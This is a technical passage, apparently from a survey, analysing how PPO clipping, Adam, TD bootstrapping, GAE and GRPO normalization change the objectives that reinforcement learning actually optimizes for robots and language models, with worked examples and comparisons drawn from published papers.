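The relative limit is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 changes it by only one percentage point, but the ratio of 2 is far outside the clipping range. Lowering another token's probability from 0.9 to 0.72 changes it by 18 points, yet the ratio of 0.8 is still allowed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a structural flaw, because language models have huge vocabularies in which rare tokens together hold a non-trivial share of the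 probability. It proposes limiting an estimate of the overall change in the distribution instead. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the clip but makes its range depend on the token's probability.

### How clipping changes entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it, compared with an update without clipping.

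The cap's effect on rare tokens may explain this. When one token dominates, mostly rare tokens reach the ends of the clipping range. For example, a rare token with probability 0.01 and a dominant one with 0.99 give an entropy of 0.056. An unclipped update that doubled the rare token's probability would raise entropy to 0.098, but stopping at 0.012 limits entropy to 0.065. One that halved the probability would lower entropy to 0.031, but stopping at 0.008 keeps entropy at 0.047.

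Park and colleagues' proof requires one token to be much more probable than the others. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, the most probable token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions at the start and at 92% after 360 steps. When they instead trained a freshly initialized model, whose token probabilities were nearly uniform, clipping had no systematic effect on entropy.

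The proof also uses a simplified policy with separate parameters for each state, so Park and colleagues tested the effect in a real network. They copied a model partway through training, including its optimizer state, and gave each copy the same next batch with a different clipping rule. In that one update, the upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006. Because the copies differed only in the clipping rule, this is strong evidence that clipping caused the changes.

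These changes are not part of the stated objective, which contains only expected reward. With random rewards, the true gradient is zero, but Park and colleagues still saw entropy fall when both ends of the clipping range used ε = 0.2. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, although the clip never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Clipping's effect on entropy is one proposed explanation of why random rewards can improve a model.

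With real rewards, entropy also falls because training suppresses wrong answers, but the two clips still have opposite effects. Park and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model with and without each clip, and measured how many problems from four maths benchmarks it solved at least once in 32 attempts. The average was 53.5% with both clips, 58.5% without the upper clip and 50.2% without the lower one. Single attempts succeeded about as often with both clips (38.0%) as without the upper one (38.2%), so removing the upper clip seems to have preserved variety without improving the typical answer. Each average comes from three runs, and the 32-attempt scores have standard deviations of 2.6 to 4.7 points, so the drop from removing the lower clip could be noise.

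### How much of PPO's performance comes from clipping?

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any clip or penalty. The negative average came from one task, in which the policy controlling a two-legged "half cheetah" scored far below a random policy. Versions that replaced the clip with a KL penalty on changes to the policy scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

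These results made clipping look essential. Engstrom and colleagues then examined the standard PPO code and found nine details that the paper barely mentioned or left out:

- clipping the value network's predictions, the rewards and the observations
- rescaling the rewards and normalizing the observations
- a special scheme for the initial weights
- a learning rate that falls during training
- a particular activation function (tanh)
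- a limit on the size of the gradient

They switched value clipping, reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate, four of these, on and off in all 16 combinations. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents on each of two robots. All but value clipping had a significant effect and were needed for the highest scores.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared PPO with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an older algorithm by Schulman and others. TRPO explicitly limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which is a measure of how much their probabilities differ. They trained at least 80 agents for each of these average scores:

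| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the code details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

Adding the code details raised an algorithm's score by as much as 557 on Walker, about 420 on Hopper and 444 on Humanoid. Switching between PPO and TRPO, when both had the details or both lacked them, changed the score by at most 242 on Walker, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from the details.

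The evidence that clipping itself is unnecessary is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues describe the difference between PPO with and without clipping as small, but on Walker the unclipped version scored 13% lower, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Tuning also favored the unclipped version, because the search could choose the best set of code details for it, while ordinary PPO used the standard set.

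Learning rates may explain why Schulman and colleagues saw a collapse without clipping and Engstrom and colleagues did not. Schulman and colleagues kept all other settings fixed when they removed the clip. Engstrom and colleagues retuned them, and the best learning rates for the unclipped policy were 5 to 7.5 times smaller than for ordinary PPO. Taking smaller steps seems to have had much of the same effect as clipping. This fits Döring and colleagues' bound, in which the error depends on how far the policy moves.

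The code details also affected how far the policy moved at each update, even though the clipping formula stayed the same. In Engstrom and colleagues' humanoid runs, the KL divergence between successive policies peaked halfway through training and then fell in ordinary PPO, but tended to keep rising in the version without those details.

Tomar and colleagues added the code details to both algorithms and trained them for 10 million steps instead of the usual 1 million. They reported that TRPO consistently beat PPO, contrary to the original PPO results. TRPO scored 4473 on Walker and PPO scored 1490. On a four-legged "ant", TRPO scored 4682 and PPO scored 59. Hopper was an exception, with 1979 for TRPO and 2051 for PPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

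The length of training accounts for part of this. On the ant, PPO and TRPO were tied at about 1000 after a million steps, after which PPO got worse and TRPO kept improving. Differences in tuning probably matter too, since the PPO score that Tomar and colleagues report on Walker is less than half of what Engstrom and colleagues obtained. Tomar and colleagues also ran each algorithm only five times per task. The experiments do not support a general ranking of PPO and TRPO.

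Some evidence suggests that clipping rarely takes effect when training large language models but helps keep the training stable. Chen and colleagues report that it usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on random rewards without clipping, its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

### Do the updates follow the true gradient?

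*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how closely the gradients that PPO and TRPO use agree in direction with a much more accurate estimate. Standard code for simulated robots computes each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs, while the more accurate estimate used 10 million. The agreement was poor, and sometimes zero or negative. It got worse on harder tasks and later in training, even though the robots kept improving.

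Noisy gradients can still work if they point the right way on average, as in the biased random walk described earlier. The value network helps by supplying a baseline. On the Walker task, its predictions were off by about 50%, but agents trained without any baseline earned little more than a tenth as much reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate with the true reward along the direction of each update. The two roughly agreed early in training, but later, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using a million state-action pairs per update largely restored the agreement for TRPO but not for PPO, which suggests that noise was not the only cause of the disagreement.

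These results are consistent with the surrogate matching the policy gradient at r = 1, because that match holds only for very small steps with accurate advantages, and a full PPO update takes many steps with imperfect advantages. The results do show that a rising surrogate is poor evidence of a better policy. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a PPO variant that scores each response against other responses to the same prompt, the advantages in a group add up to zero. If every response has equal total weight, the surrogate therefore starts each batch at zero, whether the model solves 10% of the problems or 90%.

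### How reward clipping and scaling change the objective

Two of the details on Engstrom and colleagues' list change the reward itself, which clipping the importance ratio does not. One limits each reward to a fixed range, usually from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 10 in the standard code. Suppose one action always earns 8, while another earns 50 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The second action is better because it earns 15 on average. With rewards limited to 10, its average falls to 3, so even an exact gradient of the clipped reward would lead to the first action. The limit also makes a loss of 1,000 count no more than a loss of 10.

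To scale rewards, the code keeps a running discounted sum, multiplying the old sum by γ and adding each new reward. It then divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the sums so far. Dividing every reward by the same positive number would not change which policy is best, but the standard deviation changes during training. A reward of 10 counts as 5 when the standard deviation is 2 and as 1 when it is 10.

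This matters when the objective contains other terms. Schulman and colleagues allow for a bonus that rewards high entropy. If J is the expected reward, s the scaling factor, H the entropy and c the fixed weight of the bonus, then the code maximizes

J/s + cH = (J + s c H) / s

The bonus therefore has an effective weight of sc relative to the original reward. With c fixed at 0.01, that weight rises from 0.02 to 0.1 when s rises from 2 to 10. Scaling also changes the effect of reward clipping. If the code scales rewards first and then clips them at 10, the limit in original units is 20 when s = 2 and 100 when s = 10.

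### What Adam does to the reward and the clip

Without such extra terms, the scale of the reward may hardly matter. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show this for GRPO and similar methods when they use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam's step for each weight is

learning rate × m / (√v + δ)

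where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the gradients and m by 100, and v by 10,000. The square root of v also grows by a factor of 100, so the step stays the same.

The cancellation fails if δ is not small compared with √v. PyTorch sets δ to 10⁻⁸, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵. If √v is also 10⁻⁵, the step is half as large as it would be without δ, and multiplying the rewards by 100 nearly doubles the step. The cancellation also fails if the objective includes a KL penalty, because doubling the rewards then in effect halves the penalty.

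This result need not conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that reward scaling strongly affects PPO, because the settings differ. Fontana and colleagues consider one constant factor and methods without a value network. In the robot experiments, the factor changed over time, the value network had to predict the scaled rewards, and the code could apply fixed limits to rewards and gradients. Adam does not cancel any of these effects. It also does not cancel a factor that differs between prompts, which changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size.

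Adam also weakens the clip. When clipping sets the gradient to zero, m still contains earlier gradients, so the weights keep moving in the same direction. With common settings, m is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and √v by √0.95 ≈ 0.975. Fontana and colleagues calculate that the first step after the gradient vanishes is about 92% as long as the last unclipped step, and the fifth is about two thirds as long. Together, the five steps cover nearly four times the length of that unclipped step.

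This calculation describes the extreme case in which clipping removes the whole gradient at once. When clipping affects fewer than 1% of tokens, the others still supply gradients that can reinforce or oppose the leftover motion. Fontana and colleagues suggest dropping the clip altogether, since GRPO also works with one step per batch. But the clip has no effect when there is only one step, so this result is little evidence that training with many steps per batch would remain stable without it.

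## How does learning from one's own value estimates change the objective?

The clip and Adam both act on advantages, which PPO computes using a value network, or critic, that predicts the return from each state. Developers often train the critic on targets that include its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. Errors in those predictions can change the values the critic converges to and, through the advantages, the policy that training favours.

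### One step of temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard bootstrapped method. Suppose the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. The code then makes three calculations:

1. The target is r + γV(s′), where V is the critic's current estimate.
2. The TD error δ is the target minus V(s).
3. The change in the weights is the learning rate times δ∇V(s).

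For example, suppose state A always leads to state B without a reward, and B ends the episode with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The critic has a single weight w and estimates the values as w and 2w. If w = 0.5, the target for A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and A's estimated value is 0.5, so δ = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises w to 0.54.

TD learning differs from gradient descent on the squared error because the target also depends on w. The derivative of δ²/2 is δ(γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s)), and TD learning ignores the part that contains ∇V(s′). Here the full derivative is 0.4 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.32, so gradient descent would lower w, whereas TD learning raises it. Raising w increases A's target more than its estimate. After the update, the estimate is 0.54 and the target is 0.972, so the error has grown from 0.4 to 0.432.

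Ignoring that part makes sense because B is closer to the reward, so its estimate should correct A's, but the full derivative would also pull B's estimate towards A's. As a result, TD learning generally has no effective objective. For example, if A and B have separate weights, their updates are 0.9w_B − w_A and 1 − w_B. The update for A changes with w_B at a rate of 0.9, while the update for B does not change with w_A, so the symmetry test fails. Training still finds the true values, because w_B settles at 1 and w_A then settles at 0.9.

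### What the estimates converge to

When states share weights, TD learning can converge to weights that don't best fit the true values. In the one-weight example, A contributes (1.8w − w) to the update and B contributes 2(1 − 2w). These cancel at w = 0.625, but the squared error is smallest at w = 0.58.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that when estimates are linear in fixed features, TD learning converges to weights called the projected Bellman fixed point. If these weights are used to compute the target for every state, the weights that best fit those targets, counting each state as often as the policy visits it, are the same weights. At w = 0.625, the targets are 1.125 and 1, and the best fit to them is again 0.625.

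A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the targets rely on the critic. At λ = 0, they look one step ahead, as above. At λ = 1, they use the whole observed return and no bootstrapping. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the error at the limit is at most

(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the error of the best fit. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 for λ = 0, about 6 for λ = 0.95 and 1 for λ = 1. These are upper limits, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.263 at the fixed point and 0.253 for the best fit. If the features can represent the true values exactly, TD learning finds them for any λ.

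Their longer paper, *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), explains that at λ = 1, the average update is steepest descent on the error relative to the true values. When λ is below 1, each average update is steepest descent on the error relative to the current targets, which change after every step.

### When the data come from another policy

The convergence proof assumes that the code updates each state as often as the policy visits it. If the code updates only A in the example, each update adds the learning rate times (2γ − 1)w to w, so a nonzero w grows without limit whenever γ exceeds 1/2. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.08. Starting from 1, w reaches 10 after 30 updates and about 2,200 after 100, while the true value of A remains 0.9.

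Updating B as well can keep w from diverging, but the result depends on how often A and B are each updated. If 80% of updates are for A, w settles at 2.5, which gives estimates of 2.5 for A and 5 for B. The best fit with the same weighting is w = 0.7. If more than five sixths of the updates are for A, w diverges again.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any sampling frequencies other than the policy's own, there is a task and a set of features for which one-step TD learning diverges. They also built a case in which it diverges with a nonlinear critic even when sampling matches the policy's own frequencies. They called that critic somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

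Learners often have to use data from another policy, for example when they replay old experience. Weighting each sample by its importance ratio can correct for the mismatch, but large ratios make the updates noisy. In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018), many machines collect data for a central learner using slightly outdated policies. Its correction, V-trace, multiplies each TD error by the importance ratio, capped at ρ̄.

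The cap changes which policy the critic evaluates. Take a single choice where a₁ earns 0 and a₂ earns 1. The policy that collected the data picks a₂ 10% of the time, and the learner's policy picks it 50% of the time, so the ratios are 0.56 for a₁ and 5 for a₂. Without a cap, the weighted samples give the learner's true value of 0.5. With ρ̄ = 1, a₁ has a total weight of 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5 and a₂ has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the estimate settles at 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. In general, if μ is the sampling policy and π the learner's, V-trace converges to the value of the policy

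π_ρ̄(a) = min(ρ̄μ(a), π(a)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b), π(b))

when the critic can represent every state's value separately. This policy lies between μ and π. In the example, it matches π once ρ̄ reaches 5 and approaches μ as ρ̄ approaches 0. V-trace also has a separate cap on the ratios that carry later TD errors back to earlier states, which affects the speed of learning but not the limit.

### What happens at the end of an episode

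When an episode ends, the code normally sets the value of the next state to zero. That is correct if a robot has fallen and can receive no more reward, but it may be wrong if the episode ended only because the training code stops every run after 1,000 steps.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying upright and could do so forever. With γ = 0.99, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the code treats a time limit as a real ending, the target for the last state before the limit is 1. If it bootstraps instead, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends bootstrapping at the limit when the real task has no time limit.

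A critic whose input doesn't include the time receives both kinds of target for similar states and learns a value between them. In the simplest case, the upright robot is always in the same state, and one target in every T leaves out future reward, where T is the time limit in steps. The estimate then solves V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V, which gives 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps and 67 for a limit of 200. In this case, the time limit acts as an unintended, heavier discount.

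If the real task does have a deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the limit as an ending and giving the learner the remaining time as an input. They compared the options in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move cost 1 and episodes lasted at most three steps:

- With the limit treated as an ending and no clock, the learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time.
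- With a clock, it stayed still when it had too little time to reach a goal.
- With bootstrapping at the limit, it always headed for the goal worth 50.

Staying still is best in the three-step task, while heading for the larger goal is best when there is no step limit. The same environment and rewards therefore produced policies for different objectives.

Pardo and colleagues found the same difference on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Given a clock and a limit of 300 steps, PPO learned to dive forwards at the last moment to gain distance. When it bootstrapped at the limit instead, it learned from 200-step episodes to hop for at least a million steps.

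The value assigned to end states can also shape behaviour when the reward is learned. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the learner. The learner gets a higher reward for actions that look more like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and another, log D, is never positive. Since the code gives end states a value of zero, the positive reward encourages the learner to keep the episode going and the negative one encourages it to finish early.

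If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 everywhere, the positive version gives a reward of 0.69 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 44 for an episode of 100 steps and 69 for one of 1,000. Under the negative version, the return is −69 for an episode of 1,000 steps and −0.69 for one that ends immediately. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with the positive version and this constant discriminator. Without any expert data, it reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is much of the task.

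The same reward can fail when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a task in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner that returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing takes four steps instead of two. For this learner, the ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are 0.30, 0.48 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the return is 1.06 for the learner's route and 0.77 for the expert's, so the reward favors the longer route even when the discriminator is ideal.

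Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for end states too. Their version quickly learned two robot-arm tasks that reward speed, while the version with the positive reward and zero-valued endings failed completely with 600 demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this fix turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code to add the end states. The bias from zero-valued endings doesn't depend on bootstrapping, since a full observed return also counts nothing after the end.

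### From wrong values to wrong updates

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, and the advantage estimate is the observed return minus V(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors do not bias the update. When λ is below 1, some later predictions remain in the estimate. These depend on the action, so their errors can change which action looks better.

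Suppose a language model is choosing the second-last token of an answer. After token a, the model finishes correctly 60% of the time, but the critic predicts 40%. After token b, the true rate and the prediction are both 50%. With γ = 1, the average estimate for each token, before subtracting the shared baseline, is (1 − λ) times the prediction plus λ times the true rate. This is 0.4 + 0.2λ for a and 0.5 for b. If λ is below 0.5, the expected update favours b, the worse token, however many answers the code samples. Schulman and colleagues warn that such bias can lead training to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

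"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" shows that GAE equals a discounted return in a modified task, where the TD error replaces the reward and γλ replaces the discount factor γ. Lowering λ therefore shortens the horizon, and the critic's value estimates stand in for the rewards beyond it. If the critic is exact, this causes no bias, whereas lowering γ does when the goal is total reward.

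### Why long responses caused trouble

PPO code for language models has commonly used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VAPO* that a final reward then enters the advantage of a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006. Almost everything else in that advantage comes from changes in the critic's predictions. The critic can still assign credit correctly if it is accurate, but if it isn't, its errors can outweigh the reward.

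In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied a failure of this kind in models that reason at length before answering. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with standard PPO, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two problems with the critic.

One problem came from initializing the critic from a reward model, as developers often do. The reward model has learned to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's predictions rise as the response gets longer, even if the answer is not becoming more likely to be correct. Suppose they rise by 0.001 per token. With λ = 0.95, these increases add 0.02 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.008 to that of a token with only ten TD errors left to sum. Yuan and colleagues measured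 this kind of bias towards early tokens and attributed the shorter responses to it. They removed it by first training the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy.

The other problem was that the critic's training targets also used λ = 0.95, so early predictions received almost no direct information about the final reward. Yuan and colleagues set λ = 1 for the critic and kept a lower λ for the policy. With both changes, accuracy on AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

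The run without separate λ values for the policy and the critic reached 29.4% accuracy, but its scores on AIME and a science benchmark are identical to those of a run with λ = 1 for both. The comparison therefore probably measures the benefit of a lower policy λ rather than the harm of a low critic λ.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that GAE can use any value function without biasing the policy gradient. Their derivation correctly drops V(sₜ), which is a baseline, but the remaining expression still contains the critic's later predictions. Schulman and colleagues' result and the two-token example above show that these predictions add bias when λ is below 1 and the critic is wrong.

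Yue and colleagues then made the policy's λ depend on the response length l, with λ = 1 − 1/(αl) and α = 0.05. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They removed one part of their method at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60% |
| Fixed λ for the policy | 45% |
| No separate λ for the critic | 33% |
| No pretraining of the critic | 11% |
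| Standard PPO | 5% |

The new formula extends the reach of the final reward from about 20 tokens to about 5% of the response. The reward's direct weight at the first token is still only about e^(−20), or two billionths, so the method still depends heavily on an accurate critic. This may be why removing the pretraining hurt performance the most.

Later papers disagree about how well these repairs work. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) adopts the pretraining and the critic's λ of 1 but finds them insufficient for effective value learning. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against low λ in language-model training because of the bias it introduces, and uses λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic.

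*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested the problem on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With a version of PPO that limits absolute changes in token probabilities, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. Restricting the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards, 0 to 1, made training with λ = 0.99 stable, and training the critic on the observed final reward improved it further.

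Developers often monitor a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in its targets that it predicts. In the same experiments, explained variance quickly approached 100% with bootstrapped targets while policy training remained unstable. The measure was misleading because the targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which it could match without predicting the actual rewards. Measuring explained variance against observed rewards avoids this problem.

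### When bootstrapping is worth its bias

The main argument for bootstrapping is that it reduces noise. In the two-token example, the true success rates are 60% and 50%. After 49 sampled answers for each token, the standard error of the observed difference is still 10 percentage points, as large as the true difference. With an accurate critic, the difference would be clear immediately. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that, with a well-trained critic, policies trained with λ = 0.95 or 0.99 scored about 12 points higher on AIME than one trained with λ = 1.

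Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the best choice may depend on batch size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They approximate how closely a batch gradient agrees in direction with the true gradient as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of responses or episodes in the batch, c is the agreement that an infinite batch would reach, and ν measures the noise. Suppose bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At B = 100, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. The two are equal at B = 1,500, and at B = 10,000 PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.95.

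Wei and colleagues varied the amount of bootstrapping through the α in the length-dependent formula for λ. At the first token of a long response, the final reward has a direct weight of 0.005% with α = 0.1, 14% with α = 0.5 and 51% with α = 1.5. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO beat PPO, or from which PPO no longer led:

| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
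| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| Half cheetah, 200 steps | tie from 256 | PPO always ahead at largest batch | PPO always ahead at largest batch |
| Maths | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | tie from 1,024 | tie from 256 |
| Computer terminal tasks | not tested | tie at 2,048 | tie at 2,048 |

In maths, GRPO overtook only the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO, as the bias explanation predicts. The small-batch results are weaker evidence for bootstrapping itself, because PPO's critic also supplied a baseline and had access to information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers. On the terminal tasks, which allowed up to 65,536 tokens of context, PPO lost its lead only at the largest batch size tested, though each setting had only one training run. Developers who can run only small batches of long tasks therefore have the most to gain from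 a critic.

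## What function of the success rate does GRPO maximize?

GRPO avoids the errors of a learned critic by doing without one. For each prompt, it samples a group of G responses and compares each reward Rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and every token of response i receives the advantage Aᵢ. If two of eight answers are right and the rewards are 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (The original algorithm also divides each response's contribution by its length, which has separate effects.)

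Subtracting the mean supplies a baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective.

### The arcsine objective

Davis and Recht derived the new objective for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation equal their true values, p and √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on the prompt. The average of R∇log π is ∇p, and the baseline term averages to zero, so the expected update is

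E[ (R − p) / √(p(1 − p)) × ∇log π ] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore roughly maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, compared with p for plain REINFORCE and log p for rejection sampling. The three methods multiply ∇p by different weights:

| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
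|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Under GRPO, raising a prompt's success rate by one percentage point increases the objective five times as much when the rate is 1% or 99% as when it is 50%. Rejection sampling gives extra weight only to hard prompts. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the function that either method maximizes to the plain success rate.

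### Why small groups weaken the effect

Developers often use groups of 8 or 16, for which the arcsine is only an approximation. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula. If s of the other G − 1 responses are right, the weight is the advantage that a right answer would receive plus the size of the penalty for a wrong one. Averaging over s gives

weight = Σₛ P(s) [ √((G − s − 1)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(G − s)) ]

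where P(s) is the binomial probability of s successes. When p is close to 0, the other seven answers in a group of eight are almost certainly wrong. Only the term for s = 0 remains, and it equals √7 ≈ 2.65. This is the advantage of a single right answer among eight.

The formula gives weights of 2.61 at a success rate of 1%, 2.33 at 10% and 1.86 at 50%. With groups of eight, GRPO therefore weights prompts with success rates near 0% or 100% at most 1.43 times as heavily as evenly split ones, so the function it maximizes is much closer to the plain success rate than the arcsine is. Groups of 64 raise the cap on the weight to √63 ≈ 7.9.

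The cap exists because most groups for a very hard prompt contain no right answer and so produce no update. A group is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on 215,608 maths problems, and predicts that 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64 would be unanimous. The share also changes as a model learns. *PAPO* (2026) reports that it rose from about 40% to 69% during a training run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

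### Two meanings of "difficulty bias"

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its inventors objected that the division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO gives these prompts too little weight and that Dr. GRPO does too.

The two claims use different yardsticks. Let C be the average of ∇log π over right answers minus its average over wrong answers. Li and colleagues show that GRPO's expected update is √(p(1 − p)) C and Dr. GRPO's is p(1 − p) C, and they treat an equal weight on C as neutral. But ∇log π averages to zero over all answers, and from this Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive

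∇p = p(1 − p) C

The factor that Li and colleagues call a bias therefore makes Dr. GRPO follow the gradient of the success rate. An equal weight on C would instead give ∇p / (p(1 − p)), the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). That objective weights ∇p by 4 at a success rate of 50% and by 101 at 1%. Dr. GRPO has a difficulty bias if the goal is to maximize the average log-odds, but not if it is to maximize the average success rate.

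Li and colleagues also write that Dr. GRPO mitigates the imbalance, but by their own measure Dr. GRPO increases it. A prompt with a 50% success rate has 1.7 times the weight of a prompt with a 10% success rate under GRPO, and 2.8 times under Dr. GRPO.

### When the choice of function matters

Like log p, 2 arcsin √p has the same optimum as p unless raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose a change to the weights raises one prompt's success rate from 1% to 6% and lowers a second prompt's from 50% to 40%. The average success rate falls from 25.5% to 23%, but the sum of 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.09, so the change improves GRPO's objective when groups are very large. With groups of eight, the exact formula gives a gain of about 0.13 on the first prompt and a loss of about 0.19 on the second, so the change lowers the objective.

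Training time spent on some prompts can also leave less for others. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable success rate, using groups of eight responses. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of this difference may come from step size, because at equal learning rates GRPO's expected updates are at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at every success rate.

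In real language models, the two methods have scored similarly. Li and colleagues compared them on six maths benchmarks. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, used eight and kept everything except the advantages the same:

| Comparison | Group size | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 8 | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 59.2% | 57.5% |
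| Wang and colleagues, 0.5 billion parameters | 16 | 34.24% | 34.23% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 16 | 42.80% | 42.51% |

The larger gaps in Li and colleagues' results are weak evidence about the effect of the division, because their GRPO runs also used a KL penalty and their Dr. GRPO runs did not. The nearly equal results in the better-controlled comparison fit the exact formula, which predicts only mild differences in weighting at these group sizes.

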